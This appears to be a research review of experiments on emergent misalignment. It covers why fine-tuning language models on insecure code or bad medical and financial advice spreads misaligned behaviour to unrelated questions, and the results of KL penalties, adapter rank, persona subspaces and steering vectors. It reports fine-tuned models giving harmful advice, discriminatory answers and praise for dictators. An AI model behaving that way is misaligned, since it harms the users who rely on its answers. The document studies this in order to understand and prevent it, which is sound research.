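A solution found under a penalty may be a poor example of what a narrow solution can be. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of keeping Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct aligned during harmful fine-tuning. The following three results on medical data each come from a single run.

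| Training on bad medical advice | Misaligned medical answers | Misaligned general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| With 5% selected benign data | 52.4% | 1.5% |

Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the medical examples, so it worked directly against the task. Turner and Soligo applied theirs to other domains, and their narrow models still gave plenty of bad medical advice, so the drop to 35.8% is not evidence against them. The last row matters more because it describes a model that is almost narrow, gives as much bad medical advice as the ordinary one, and was trained with no loss term to hold back changes. Comparing its norm and resistance to noise with those of the broad solution would be fairer. Rescaling would also show whether the remaining 1.5% comes from a suppressed broad direction.

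In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues repeated the medical experiment on Qwen3-8B with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using those replies for a KL penalty gave a better narrow model than adding them to the training data. Models with better general alignment still gave less of the bad medical advice they were trained to give, but longer training with the penalty reduced this trade-off. Some of the narrow solution's disadvantage may therefore come from stopping training too early. To that extent, the narrow solution would be slower to learn, which adds length under a prequential code, but no worse once learned.

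Training sometimes finds a narrow solution without a penalty or benign data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code dataset. When they trained a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights, the rate was 0.3%, and it stayed near zero across four random seeds.

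They then tested whether a smaller update would bring back the broad solution, by adding a penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to full fine-tuning. If the broad solution were nearer to the starting weights, a stronger penalty should have favoured it. Misalignment rose only from 0.12% to 1.12% at the strongest setting, still well below the adapter's rate, while the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. At that setting the model had stopped learning the task, so the run doesn't show which solution is nearer. The weaker settings are evidence against the idea that update size alone determines the outcome, although each was run only once.

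Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the training loss changes when they push activations towards a persona direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In the starting model, the loss on insecure code had a slope of −0.52 along this direction, so moving towards the persona made the code easier to predict. Along a random direction, the slope was about zero. The loss on secure code had a slope of −0.37 along the persona direction, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to harmful data.

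After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only about −0.004. Moving towards the persona no longer reduced the loss much, so there was little to push this narrow solution in that direction. The penalised medical solutions, by contrast, drifted as soon as the penalty was removed.

This natural narrow solution is specific to the task and the model. Full fine-tuning of the same model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its general answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt propose that insecure code is far from the misaligned persona in the model's representations, so a method with enough capacity produces a dedicated solution for it, while bad medical advice is close enough that training on it also shifts the model toward the persona. They reached this account mainly by ruling out others, and their direct measure of distance separated the datasets only weakly. If they are right,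 whether the broad change is easier depends on the data, the starting model and the kind of update.

### A search through learning schedules

Another way to look for a natural narrow solution is to keep the objective and data fixed and change the path training takes. Zhang and colleagues did this with risky financial advice, searching over 29 learning schedules.

They looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions, and recorded the largest advantage in alignment score. On the standard set of 24 questions it was 16 to 17 points out of 100. This is weak evidence of a better solution, because the 29 runs form 406 pairs, and the largest of so many noisy differences will be large by chance when there are few questions. The largest advantage was only about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful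 subjects.

The runs averaged only 18 out of 100 for alignment on those 320 questions. A narrow solution would probably have scored tens of points higher, so none of the schedules seems to have produced one. Lower training loss again went with greater misalignment across these runs, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the same questions.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar link by changing the data. They trained OLMo 3 7B on only the 20% of bad-advice examples with the least influence on broad misalignment. This reduced broad misalignment, but partly because the model learned the narrow task less well. Its rate of bad advice within the domain fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

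The schedules failed, which shows that training can easily reach the broad solution in many ways, but this is weak evidence that no natural narrow solution exists. The loss curves mostly converged, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum. They also used adapters throughout, so they didn't test the full fine-tuning that stayed narrow on insecure code.

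### Predicting which questions change

A broad solution affects some questions more than others. In a Qwen coding model that Zhang and colleagues trained on insecure code, the average harmlessness score ranged from 74 out of 100 on one version of a question about making money quickly to almost 100 on several others. They tested whether the model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict these differences.

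For each question, they took the activation vector $a$ at the last layer and computed its squared projection, $(a \cdot d_j)^2$, onto each of 150 random directions $d_j$. They then fitted a linear regression that gives weak predictors a weight of zero, using these 150 numbers to predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. None of 200 shuffles of the scores gave a comparable result.

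Activations from the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant, worked about as well. The uneven spread therefore depends partly on how the model learned to represent each question during pretraining. It also depends on the fine-tuning data, because models trained on different datasets were not misaligned on exactly the same questions.

This fits a graded spread, in which questions that resemble the training data change more. It also fits a uniform change, because the same shift in the odds of a harmful answer produces very different scores when questions start with different odds. The pretrained model's scores correlated with the fine-tuned models' scores at about 0.3, so some questions may invite harmful answers more readily. Because the directions were random, the regression can't separate the effect of a question's resemblance to the training data from that of its subject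 or wording.

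## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Activations recorded before fine-tuning partly predict which questions the model will answer differently afterward, but they don't show what the update does. Researchers have studied the update by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning and by adding or removing particular directions. If the update amounted to one fixed vector, that would fit the idea that training adds something with a short description, but it wouldn't explain why the vector affects so many subjects.

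### Adapters that act like one vector

Wang and colleagues ran their Gemma 3 12B experiments on tasks that require a model to draw a conclusion no single training example states. In one task, they trained the model on examples in which the riskier of two options was always chosen but never called risky, then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, the examples gave distances from "City 12345" to other cities, and they tested whether the model could name the hidden city.

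The finding that most adapters push activations along almost the same line regardless of the text rests on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly every pair of vectors that such an adapter added at these tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so this doesn't show that the adapter added the same amount everywhere. If an adapter added 10 units along a direction on medical prompts and 0.1 units on all others, its outputs on any two prompts would have a cosine similarity of 1, even though the adapter is gated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the adapter's outputs into one fixed vector and used it in place of the adapter. On a task about hidden mathematical functions, the fixed vector produced some of the same transfer, but less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on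 every task without a trigger. For the city and function tasks, though, the team added the vector only at the code name, so the change still depended on the input.

Repeated training runs on the same function gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Many vectors can therefore do the same job, which makes a solution shorter to describe. If 1 random vector in 1,000 works, a sender and receiver who agree on a list of random vectors in advance need only about 10 bits to identify one that works. The trained vectors also had little similarity to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations on the real name and on the code name. So training doesn't simply recover the direction that the model already uses for a concept.

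None of these tasks involved emergent misalignment, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar constant shift in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six trained on bad advice. They ran each model and its version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added a scaled version of this difference to a model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

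The constant part of the update therefore pushes the model towards the topic as well as the trait, because every training reply was about finance and a constant push towards finance lowers the loss. In models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the activation along the direction of this constant shift with the starting model's value. The loss rose on the training documents but fell on ordinary web text in two of three models. The shift thus lowers the loss on the training data and usually raises it on other text, but a narrow dataset contains no examples of that other text.

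Some training methods install a constant vector more readily than others. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied how one copy of a model can pick up another copy's trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher model that it loves cats, had it write number sequences, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student came to prefer cats mainly because it learned a vector close to the one the instruction had added to the teacher's activations. Restoring the starting model's activations along the student's vector removed more than half of the effect.

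Students also learned random vectors that the team had added to a teacher. A random vector has no short description in terms of the model's concepts, so gradient descent can find a constant shift that doesn't match an existing concept. But full fine-tuning didn't transfer the animal preference in any of the three models tested. Plain gradient descent on an adapter didn't transfer it either, even when its training loss was about as low as with the adaptive optimiser Adam. If training always found the shortest update, the choice of optimiser wouldn't matter. The weak result for full fine-tuning also fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that training on insecure code caused less misalignment when they trained all the weights than when they trained an adapter.

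### Conditional behaviour from an unconditional vector

A single vector made Gemma choose the risky option only after a trigger, which is surprising if you expect a fixed vector to always change behaviour in the same way. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention query, and a small calculation shows how this could produce the result. Each token the model can attend to has a key $k$ and a weight roughly proportional to $e^{q \cdot k}$, where $q$ is the query.

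Adding a vector at the last token changes its query from $q$ to $q + \Delta q$, which multiplies the weight on a token with key $k$ by

$$e^{\Delta q \cdot k}.$$

If $\Delta q \cdot k$ is 5 for the trigger and 0 for all other tokens, the trigger's weight becomes about 148 times larger before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the trigger is absent, the attention weights don't change.

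On this explanation, the starting model already supplies the condition, and the update only has to use it. If vectors that use the condition are as common as vectors that act on every prompt, the extra description length of the gate, $g$, is zero, and simplicity gives no reason to expect the broad solution.

In this experiment, the vector needed a condition to fit the training data, because always favouring risk would have produced a high loss. Harmful medical data contain no contrasting examples, so the result shows that a condition can be easy to learn when it is needed to fit the data, but not what happens when it isn't. A topic may also be harder to use as a condition than a fixed trigger. In Turner and Soligo's experiments, the narrow medical vector needed a larger norm than the broad one, so by that measure restricting the behaviour to medicine did add complexity.

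### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If a short update produces a broad trait, the starting model should already contain something for the update to act on. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf fixed one reply to each question and ran it through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. The reply is identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the prompt's description of the writer.

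Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain, which span a rank-4 subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activations. Two domains' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more, at 0.80, because formality looks much the same in every domain. But about 82% of the shared persona core lies outside the shared style core, so style doesn't fully explain the persona directions.

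The next step was to remove the persona component from the activations $h$ at three layers while fine-tuning the model on bad advice:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - UU^{\top}h.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf compared this with three other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | Random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
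| Remove from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove from activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Block weight updates along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% | Not run |
| Add to the starting model | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the strongest dose at which almost all answers stayed coherent. Smaller doses gave 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8%. Directions that exist before fine-tuning are therefore enough to make this model broadly misaligned. This makes it more plausible that a short update could do the same.

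The result in the first row is harder to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, with its score on that narrow task falling from 90% to zero. In the earlier example of two updates, the broad one adds $b$ and the narrow one adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$. Removing $b$ from the activations blocks both, so the experiment can't show which update would have been shorter. Part of the fall also comes from the scoring, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment scores. Anything that raises alignment everywhere therefore counts as a failure to learn bad advice.

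Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. By then, the model may express the trait in other ways, or the intervention may be weaker.

The third row shows that a short description of the activations needn't give a short description of the weights. Nadaf stopped two types of weight matrix from changing in ways that write directly along the subspace, and misalignment stayed almost the same. The model could apparently produce the same shift in another way. In published models trained on bad advice, the component along the subspace was only about 0.3% of the weight change. A code for the whole update would also have to describe the other 99.7%, although some of that probably encodes the style of the training replies.

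All of this comes from one model that had already been through assistant training. Nadaf didn't extract the subspace from the pretrained model, so it is unclear whether pretraining or assistant training created it.

### Stiff directions and short updates

One version of the simplicity account equates simple solutions with flat ones, whose weights need less precision. Nadaf tested for an extreme form of flatness by moving the starting model's weights a distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction and measuring the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. For small steps this grows as

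$$D(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}.$$

An exponent $\beta$ of 2 means ordinary curvature, like the bottom of a bowl. A larger exponent means the bottom is unusually flat. The persona directions had an exponent of 2.001 and random directions had 2.002, so neither was unusually flat. To check that the method could detect a flat direction, Nadaf ran it on an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, and it returned 4.00.

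The persona directions also had 6.9 times the total curvature of the random ones, so a small step of the same length changes the model's predictions about seven times as much on average. This is evidence against a simplicity account based on flatness, but it fits one based on distance. If the curvature $c$ is seven times larger, a step $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ times as long produces the same KL divergence, and its squared length is one-seventh as large. Turner and Soligo's broad solutions likewise had a smaller norm and a larger KL divergence than their narrow ones.

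Higher curvature adds little to the description length of a rounded update. A direction with seven times the curvature needs $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 7 \approx 1.4$ more bits of precision. Eight such directions need about 11 more bits in total, while a vector's values can take thousands of bits.

The curvature result doesn't apply directly to the persona subspace that existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf measured the sevenfold difference along eight directions in weight space, built from the updates of three models that had already become misaligned. Nadaf didn't measure how closely these directions match the persona subspace, which lies in activation space. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing predictions, so any successful update may favour directions of high curvature, and the comparison with random directions can't rule this out. Directions taken from harmless fine-tuning would be a better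 control, but Nadaf didn't test them.

### What the first training step predicts

Nadaf also used gradients in the starting model to forecast the effects of training. For each of 75 prompts unrelated to the training data, the margin $M$ is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The first step of Adam moves every trainable weight by almost the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The predicted effect on the margin is therefore

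$$R = \nabla M(\theta_0) \cdot u, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data. A positive $R$ means that the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

$R$ correlated with later changes in the margin at 0.77 to 0.80, up to 375 steps into training. These correlations mostly reflect how easily the margin changes for each prompt, since the values of $R$ for insecure code and for the educational version of the same code correlated at 0.99 across prompts.

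The insecure and educational datasets contain the same code and differ only in the user's stated purpose, so the small remaining difference between their effects is the part that bears on inference about the author. Insecure code had the higher $R$ on 69% of the prompts, and the average difference was about 7% of the two datasets' shared effect. Ordinary harmless chat pushed the margin towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5–8.0%, the opposite of the expected order. In this model, the data's apparent intent affects the first gradient, but most of the movement in the margin has some other cause.

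Nadaf reports another result that supports author inference. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over four domains raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained adapters did. Author inference predicts this because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a generally bad author than the same amount in one field. A simplicity account makes the same prediction, since a gate that covers four domains takes longer to describe than a gate for one. The extra effect was about a tenth of the total change, and the share of answers the judge rated as misaligned didn't reliably rise with the number of domains.

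### Shared attention heads and separate directions

If different harmful datasets select the same trait, the resulting models should change in similar ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Each attention layer in these models has several heads, which each move information between tokens in their own way. For each copy, they inserted the output of one head at a time into the starting model and measured how far this moved the activations towards a misaligned direction.

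Three of the five highest-ranked heads, out of 368 candidates, were the same in all three copies. Three random sets of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. Replacing each copy's top five heads with the starting model's versions reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, 51% to 13% for the financial one and 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers had much less effect. The heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another, they recovered on average 59–119% of the original effect on the model's preference between fixed answers.

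These results show that the three copies depend on some of the same machinery. They don't show what that machinery represents, and the generation test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consist of advice, which may explain the overlap better than their harmfulness does.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity does not hold when the format changes. In an Olmo model, the misaligned directions produced by medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing a medically trained model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

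This is consistent with Nadaf's finding that the starting model represents reckless writers similarly across domains, including code, because a model can have a shared persona direction that fine-tuning on some datasets doesn't use. Nadaf's evidence that separately trained models converge on one direction comes from the same three kinds of advice that Haseeb and Tahir used.

Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example by putting bad medical advice inside a Python function. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the conversational ones. A simplicity account can explain this if the condition "only when writing code" adds little to the description length. The distance between training and test data can also explain it, since most test questions are conversational and so look less like the code data.

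In their main experiment, the team measured how far 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts in the starting model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer the centre received more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

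Distance is also only part of the explanation. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in three models.

They argue that the fine-tuned models haven't acquired a general evil persona. When they instead used a system prompt to make the starting models act evil, harmfulness had almost no relation to distance on average. But the relation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. A system prompt also sets the persona for every question, while fine-tuning may make a character more likely mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. A graded pattern is therefore evidence against a complete switch of persona but compatible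 with a partial one.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the replies differed in length. Nadaf answers that the length problem was in the safe replies generated for the realignment phase, and that the study's internal comparison had no random baseline. The dispute is another reason to give more weight to interventions with matched controls than to similarities between directions.

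### Spread without a bad author

Language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for some features overlap, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens those it overlaps with. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first adds 3 units along the second. Behaviour could spread this way without the model learning a short general rule or inferring anything about the author. Similarity between prompts can have the same effect because, as in the earlier linear model, a weight change affects similar inputs in similar ways.

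*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) tested this second possibility with training data that contained no sign of a bad author. One dataset contained advice to choose animals by sex for breeding, which is normal on a farm. After training on 1,000 such examples, four models gave discriminatory or otherwise misaligned answers to 29–51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from 0.6–3.4%. Training on advice to share or keep research data similarly led models to give bad advice about users' private data.

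The farming questions and the workplace questions had very similar activations in the starting models, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. To test whether this similarity helped cause the misalignment, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, but the models also learned the training replies somewhat less well. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, while ordinary training reduced it to 0.94.

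Simplicity could also explain this spread, since "choose by sex" is shorter than "choose by sex if the question is about animals". Author inference explains it less easily, because a sensible farming adviser would write the same replies. Overlap between prompts is the most direct explanation and the only one of the three that the experiment manipulated.

However, the behaviour spread much less widely than in emergent misalignment. No model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions more than 2% of the time. The misaligned directions from the three datasets were also nearly at right angles to one another, with no sign of a common trait. Similarity between prompts can explain why a behaviour spreads from cattle breeding to hiring, but it doesn't easily explain why training on bad medical advice would lead a model to praise dictators. Nadaf's injection experiment is better evidence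 about that wider spread, because adding directions derived from descriptions of a reckless writer produced misaligned answers across unrelated subjects.

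## Experiments that vary adapter rank, regularisation and training time

Every fine-tuning run has settings for adapter rank, training time and regularisation, which means any method that limits how far training changes a model. Researchers can vary these settings without having to construct a narrow solution by hand. If training finds the shortest change that fits the data, the settings should affect how far harmful behaviour spreads, and three predictions seem to follow:

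1. Tighter constraints on the update make transfer broader.
2. More capacity lets the model learn the task more narrowly.
3. The simpler, broad solution appears early in training.

Each prediction depends on a particular version of the simplicity account.

### What each version predicts

Suppose the broad solution takes 1,000 bits and the narrow one 1,100, as in the earlier calculation. An adapter that can hold only 1,050 bits has room for the broad solution but not the narrow one. Tighter constraints therefore broaden transfer if rank limits how many bits the adapter can hold and that limit is too low to fit the narrow solution's gate.

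Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, probably has room for a narrow solution that changes the model's behaviour only on medical questions. Turner and Soligo found such a solution using a single steering vector, which has half as many trainable parameters as a rank-1 adapter on a square matrix.

A budget of 2,000 bits has room for both solutions, but a learner that always settles on the shorter one would still learn the broad one. More capacity leads to narrower learning only if the narrow solution also fits the data better. That is plausible for insecure code, where a change specific to coding might capture details that general malice doesn't. If the narrow solution saved 0.1 bits on each of 6,000 examples, it would save 600 bits in total, more than the 100 bits that the gate adds. There would be no such saving for bad medical advice if both solutions predicted it equally well.

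If short means close to the starting weights, neither of these predictions follows. In the earlier linear model, every medical prompt has the input $x = (c, 1)$ and a target of 1. With a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ added to the squared error on one such prompt, the best weights are

$$w = \frac{x}{\|x\|^2 + \lambda}.$$

The output is then $(c^2+1)/(c^2+1+\lambda)$ on medical prompts and $c^2/(c^2+1+\lambda)$ on all others. When $c$ is 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 lowers the medical output from 1 to 0.5 and the other output from 0.5 to 0.25. The model learns less, but half of what it learns still spreads to other prompts. Stopping early has the same effect, because gradient descent always moves the weights along $x$.

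Prequential coding leads to a prediction about timing, because it defines a short solution as one the model learns quickly. Broad misalignment should then appear before the model masters the task, or at least at the same time. It might fade later if a narrow solution fits better.

### Adapter rank and insecure code

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested the budget idea at the research organisation FAR.AI. The hypothesis was that a constrained adapter has little room to build task-specific features, so it amplifies a malicious persona the model already has. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter would learn too little to matter and a very large one would behave like full fine-tuning.

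Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code dataset at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, as the hypothesis predicted.

However, only around 2% of answers were misaligned. In a test with 800 answers, a true rate of 2% gives about 16 misaligned ones, with a standard error of 4, so it is hard to tell where a peak lies. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. Most of the others produced little misalignment at any rank, and some followed a different pattern.

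The fall at high ranks has other possible causes. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision to save memory, so precision changed along with rank. Models with lower loss also answered in code more often. The judge tends to rate such answers as incoherent, and the coherence threshold removes them. Cundy still found statistically significant misalignment at high ranks, which suggests that a tight constraint isn't the only cause of misalignment.

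Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer trend when they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same data.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment also fell among prose answers, so a switch to answering in code doesn't explain the trend. The larger adapters seem to have learned the coding task somewhat better while showing less misalignment outside it. The budget version predicts this if a dedicated coding solution fits better.

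Both studies found that misalignment falls at high ranks, but their results differ at the lowest ranks. Cundy found little misalignment there, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. The two studies used different versions of the model and different prompt formats, and rates also vary between runs. In a separate set of rank-32 runs, Drake and Eberstadt found an average of 3.4%, compared with 5.1% in the table. When they repeated the experiment on the 7B and 14B models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The evidence that small adapters broaden transfer therefore comes from one dataset and from 32B models in one family.

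Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no misalignment in the 32B model, but full fine-tuning differs from a large adapter in more than capacity. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine similarity between the average change in activations and the persona direction. The similarity appeared to fall steadily toward zero as adapter rank increased, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning instead moved the model away from the persona, with a similarity of −0.10 for insecure code and a negative value for secure code as well.

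Full fine-tuning didn't keep the effects of harmful advice narrow either. The share of general answers that were misaligned was 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous advice about extreme sports. The budget version is consistent with these results if a narrow solution fits the advice data no better than a broad one, but nobody measured how well each fits before training. Drake and Eberstadt also didn't train adapters on the advice data, so they couldn't test whether rank matters there.

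Rank made little difference to the direction of change in smaller models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how training moved four 7–9B models along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One combination of these directions accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. This combination stayed almost the same at ranks 4, 16 and 128, with cosine similarities of at least 0.94. Full fine-tuning on harmful data moved the models in nearly the same direction as adapters did. But in two of the models, harmless training on maths problems produced a smaller change in that direction, so the direction is not specific to misalignment.

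### Transfer that follows a line

Comparing misalignment rates can mislead if one setting simply teaches the task better than another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, dealt with this by plotting the rate of a behaviour outside the training domain against its rate inside. They found an approximately straight line on the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

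Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates inside and outside the training domain, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

In a made-up example, the line has $\alpha = -0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, its position is 1. The predicted position for home-repair questions is −0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which converts back to an unsafe-answer rate of 58%. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted home-repair rate is 34%.

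The team trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice, then tested them on other kinds of advice. They also trained models to be sycophantic, or to agree with whatever the user believes. Learning rates ranged from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, so the models learned almost nothing in some runs and learned the behaviour thoroughly in others. For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation.

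One exception was transfer from extreme sports to medicine, where OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When the team predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared adapters of rank 1 to 256 with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For any one pair of domains, the slopes differed by at most 0.13. In the made-up example, increasing the slope from 0.6 to 0.73 would raise the predicted rate only from 58% to 63%. This is evidence against the predictions that tighter constraints broaden transfer and that more capacity narrows it. It doesn't contradict Drake and Eberstadt's result in the 32B model, since they used insecure code and also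 found that rank made little difference in their 14B model.

The slopes also differed by at most 0.13 across weight-decay settings, but this is a weaker test. A run on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 has 128 steps, so with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the strongest decay setting, 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by at most about 0.013% in total. Under full fine-tuning, weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the starting model, so it doesn't directly limit the length of the update.

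The linear model predicts a roughly straight line, because a fixed share of the change spreads however much the model learns. A slope of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the change spreads, but an equal change on both domains would also give a slope below 1 if home-repair questions vary more than medical ones in how readily they get unsafe answers. Differences between training methods on the same pair of domains are easier to interpret.

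The lines also describe transfer between related kinds of advice, which are more alike than medical advice and praise for dictators. The team's judge labelled 25.4% of about 547,000 answers to medical and home-repair questions unsafe, while 4.3% counted as misaligned under the alignment and coherence thresholds usually used to test for emergent misalignment. The slopes were similar under both methods.

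### A penalty that moves models off the line

The KL penalty used by Kaczér and colleagues reduced transfer by more than weaker learning of the task would explain. Their starting model gave misaligned answers to 0.23% of medical questions and 0.08% of general ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised these rates to 51.7% and 19.8%. If the general rate is plotted against the medical rate on probit scales, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.8.

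With the penalty, the medical rate was 35.8%. At that rate, the line predicts about 12% misalignment on general questions, but the measured figure was 1.6%. The calculation uses single runs and assumes the line is straight between its two points, but the gap is large.

So a tighter constraint made transfer narrower, even though the team applied it only to the medical training examples. In Turner and Soligo's experiments, the narrow solution had a smaller KL divergence than the broad one but a larger norm. Whether tighter constraints should broaden transfer therefore depends on which quantity they limit.

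Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising the squared distance between the two models' activations. This had almost no effect, leaving 20.2% of general answers and 51.3% of medical answers misaligned. The penalty was probably too weak to constrain either kind of behaviour, so the result is little evidence for or against using activation distance to measure description length.

### Which layers change

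The choice of which layers to update made a larger difference than the rank of the update. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. Training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For transfer from medicine to home repair, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

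They also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe advice in the training domain. Where both rates were at least 50%, training the last layers gave less transfer in 94% of comparisons, and the median difference was 28 percentage points. Including runs that had learned little reduced the median difference to 2 points.

Training fewer layers doesn't consistently raise or lower transfer. In OLMo 3 7B, the slope for transfer from medicine to extreme sports was 0.82 when all layers could change, 1.15 when only the first three could, and 0.69 when only the last three could. In the transformer models, the first three and last three layers have the same number of trainable values, so that number can't explain the difference between training the first three and training the last three.

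A simplicity account could explain this if a gate takes fewer bits in late layers, where the model already represents the question's topic. Researchers could test this by measuring how easily the topic can be extracted at each layer and checking whether the slopes vary with it. The explanation would also have to cover tasks without a harmful trait. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the early layers again gave steeper slopes on other kinds of text and other languages.

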